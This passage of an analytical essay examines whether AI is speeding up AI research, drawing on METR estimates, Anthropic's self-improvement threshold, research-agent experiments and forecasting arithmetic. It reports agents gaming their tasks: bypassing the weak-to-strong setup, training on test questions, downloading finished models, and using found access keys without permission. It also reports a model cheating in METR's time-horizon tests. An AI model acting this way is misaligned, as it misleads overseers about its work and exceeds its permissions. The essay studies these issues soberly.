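| Progress on Anthropic's capability index | 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Progress on the same index, with unreleased models included | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
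| Overall progress on well-defined tasks | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR |

METR's two estimates compare recent progress with earlier progress, and the overall estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that share.

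If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, and other changes at the company account for the rest, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use the models mainly as assistants, so the speed-up does not depend on AI doing research by itself.

The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on the rest of research. Progress in the baseline period may also have been unusually slow. The estimate depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a steady rate with one jump, at Mythos.

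METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's judgement is still worth more than Anthropic's alone, especially because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

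### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy requires additional precautions if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which the company defines as doubling the earlier pace. For most of 2026, it found no doubling. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model was well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends".

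In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

News reports in November seem to contradict each other on whether Anthropic has reached the self-improvement threshold, mainly because the company changed its share prospectus. In the 2 November version, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the threshold but said it had not found any current model to be over it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on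 Gizmodo.

The policy applies when Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one, so the company can meet the threshold because of what it expects from its next models. The later version therefore doesn't require a sudden breakthrough in those eight days. Playtech describes the change as a reassessment of future risks and adds that there is no evidence of a system that improves itself autonomously. The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed in the system card for Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that this is hard to reconcile with METR's figure of 1.9.

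Anthropic also warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and that errors in current models could spread to later ones, "compounding across successive versions" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). Companies list many possible risks in such documents, so the warning is not evidence that either has happened. But the second risk follows from using models to build their successors. If Claude has a blind spot and writes the tests for its successor, the successor can inherit the blind spot and the tests can fail to detect it.

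### Research agents under test

Company-wide figures combine the work of AI and people. Experiments in which agents work on a whole research problem separate the two more clearly, although people still set the problem.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

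(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the student gets 70 per cent, but would have got 80 per cent with correct labels, the score is 0.5. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of work in total.

That is an impressive result, on a problem that suited agents well because people had chosen a question with a single score to raise and the agents could test ideas against it repeatedly. Their best method worked well on new mathematics problems and less well on code. Anthropic also tried the method when training a production model and found no statistically significant improvement.

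Some agents also bypassed the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it had the student use that answer and ignore the teacher. Another, which was supposed to have the student judge programs, ran them instead and read off the results. Anthropic disqualified these attempts, but somebody had to recognise them first.

PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests agents on a larger part of model development. An agent gets a base model, one graphics chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark, using any training method. Models trained by the best agent in the paper averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' developers had trained for general use. On one narrow task, calling software functions, a model trained by an agent scored 89 per cent, while the developers' version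 scored 67 per cent.

The agents sometimes broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. On an automatic score, all three would have looked like better model training. In a company, this would matter most where agents both train a model and report how well the training worked.

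Research that has no agreed answer is even harder to score. Anthropic points out that on a benchmark of reproducing published results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to solving nearly all of it fifteen months later. In those tasks, though, the agent has a known result to aim for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) instead gave agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors may favour their own approach. The result still suggests that agents are now better at running experiments than at choosing and interpreting them.

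### How cheating changes a forecast

Many forecasters extrapolate from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring those attempts gave 71 hours. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

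The choice has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose horizons double every four months, and a forecaster wants to know when they will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year:

| Starting horizon in June 2026 | Doublings needed | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 7.5 | December 2028 |
| 71 hours | 4.8 | January 2028 |
| 270 hours | 2.9 | June 2027 |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for deciding what work to trust the model with, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to honestly solve the tasks it cheated on. Rerunning those tasks with the loophole closed would test this better than any scoring rule.

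A rising rate of cheating also distorts the trend. If newer models find more loopholes and the scorer misses them, the measured horizon grows faster than the models' ability to do the tasks without cheating. A forecaster could then mistake reward hacking for the acceleration expected from recursive self-improvement.

### When gains compound

Suppose one round of AI-assisted research adds 10 points to some score of capability, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. After many rounds, the total approaches

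10 / (1 − r)

if r is below 1. With r at one half, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20, twice the first gain. If each round yields as much as the last or more, the total has no bound:

| r | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | None |

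The value of r depends on two opposing effects. A better model does more research with the same resources, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. If the new model is 1.5 times as productive and an equal gain now takes twice the work, r is 0.75. If the same gain takes only 1.2 times the work, r is 1.25.

The length of each round matters too. Suppose every round adds 10 points, the first takes twelve months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into two years. This couldn't happen in practice, because building chips and running experiments takes some minimum time. But progress per year can still speed up while the gain per round stays the same, so anyone who estimates r needs to record how long each round takes as well as its gain.

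A single speed-up is not enough to determine r. Progress at Anthropic may have doubled in pace and may stay at that pace, which would bring next year's advances sooner without any further acceleration. Evidence of compounding would be a pace that keeps rising because the models have improved. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's report. That estimate and the later figures of 1.7 for Haiku and 1.9 from METR cannot be treated as successive rounds of improvement, because METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one as a result of including unreleased models.

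The most useful data would come from the test of improvers described earlier. Having two successive models improve the same starting model, with equal budgets and equal human help, would show how much more productive the newer one is. Running the same improver on an older and a newer starting model would show how much harder improvements have become. Both comparisons need to be repeated, because if each measured gain has an uncertainty of 20 per cent, the ratio of two gains has an uncertainty of about 28 per cent, which is too much to distinguish a ratio of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

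Published loops so far give little evidence of whether gains grow or shrink from one round to the next. SelfWrite's accepted gains went up and down between rounds, and the improved AIDE² agent was about as good at improving agents as the one people had built. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes another experiment, in which a system called A-Evolve-Training tried ways to train a model with 30 billion weights and used the results to plan its next attempts. It made modest gains over four rounds. If r is the ratio of each gain to the one before, a first gain of 10 points would lead to a total of about 34 after four rounds for r = 0.9 and 46 for r = 1.1. Noisy scores could easily hide that difference.

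### Will progress keep accelerating?

Those who expect AI progress to accelerate think this could happen before AI replaces researchers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes two meanings of recursive self-improvement. In the modest sense, AI makes a laboratory more productive and the gains compound. In the strong sense, an AI system designs its own successor without people. Clark argues in *Import AI 460* that Anthropic shows signs of the modest form, and he puts the chance of the strong form by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. He does not call the evidence conclusive, and he has not yet seen the models produce ideas that change the direction of the field.

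Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that such self-improvement was starting across the industry. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that he therefore called for companies to improve their models more slowly. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief executive Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that they aimed to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time, which gives the second some credibility, although OpenAI also decided what counted as meeting the first.

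METR's findings strengthen this side's case. If assistants directed by people have already nearly doubled the pace, more capable ones could raise it further by taking over review, planning and other work that now limits it. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, data or computing power over the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion.

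The companies have incentives to report both more and less acceleration. Anthropic was selling shares while it published these figures, and a fast-improving product appeals to investors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan. But crossing its own threshold commits Anthropic to costly precautions, which gives it a reason to report less acceleration.

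In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for signs of faster research in OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found that the results were flat. This is a fair challenge to claims based on the amount of code produced, since faster research should eventually show up in research results. Naam wrote before METR published its study, and flat scores on one company's tasks do not rule out faster progress at another.

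Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He calls the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". John Thickstun of Cornell University, who is less dismissive, says in the ABC News report that models have helped to build their successors for years by writing code, but that attempts to have them train new models have brought small improvements and no big creative leaps.

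Bentley's objection is strong against a sudden explosion but weaker against a sustained acceleration. If a third of research time goes on waiting for experiments to run, instant thinking could make research at most three times as fast until someone adds chips or finds experiments that need fewer. But that would still fit three years of progress into one, and people can keep adding chips. The remaining disagreement is about whether the models can learn to choose good questions and recognise good answers. The authors who rejected the agents' papers thought the models had not yet learned to do this.
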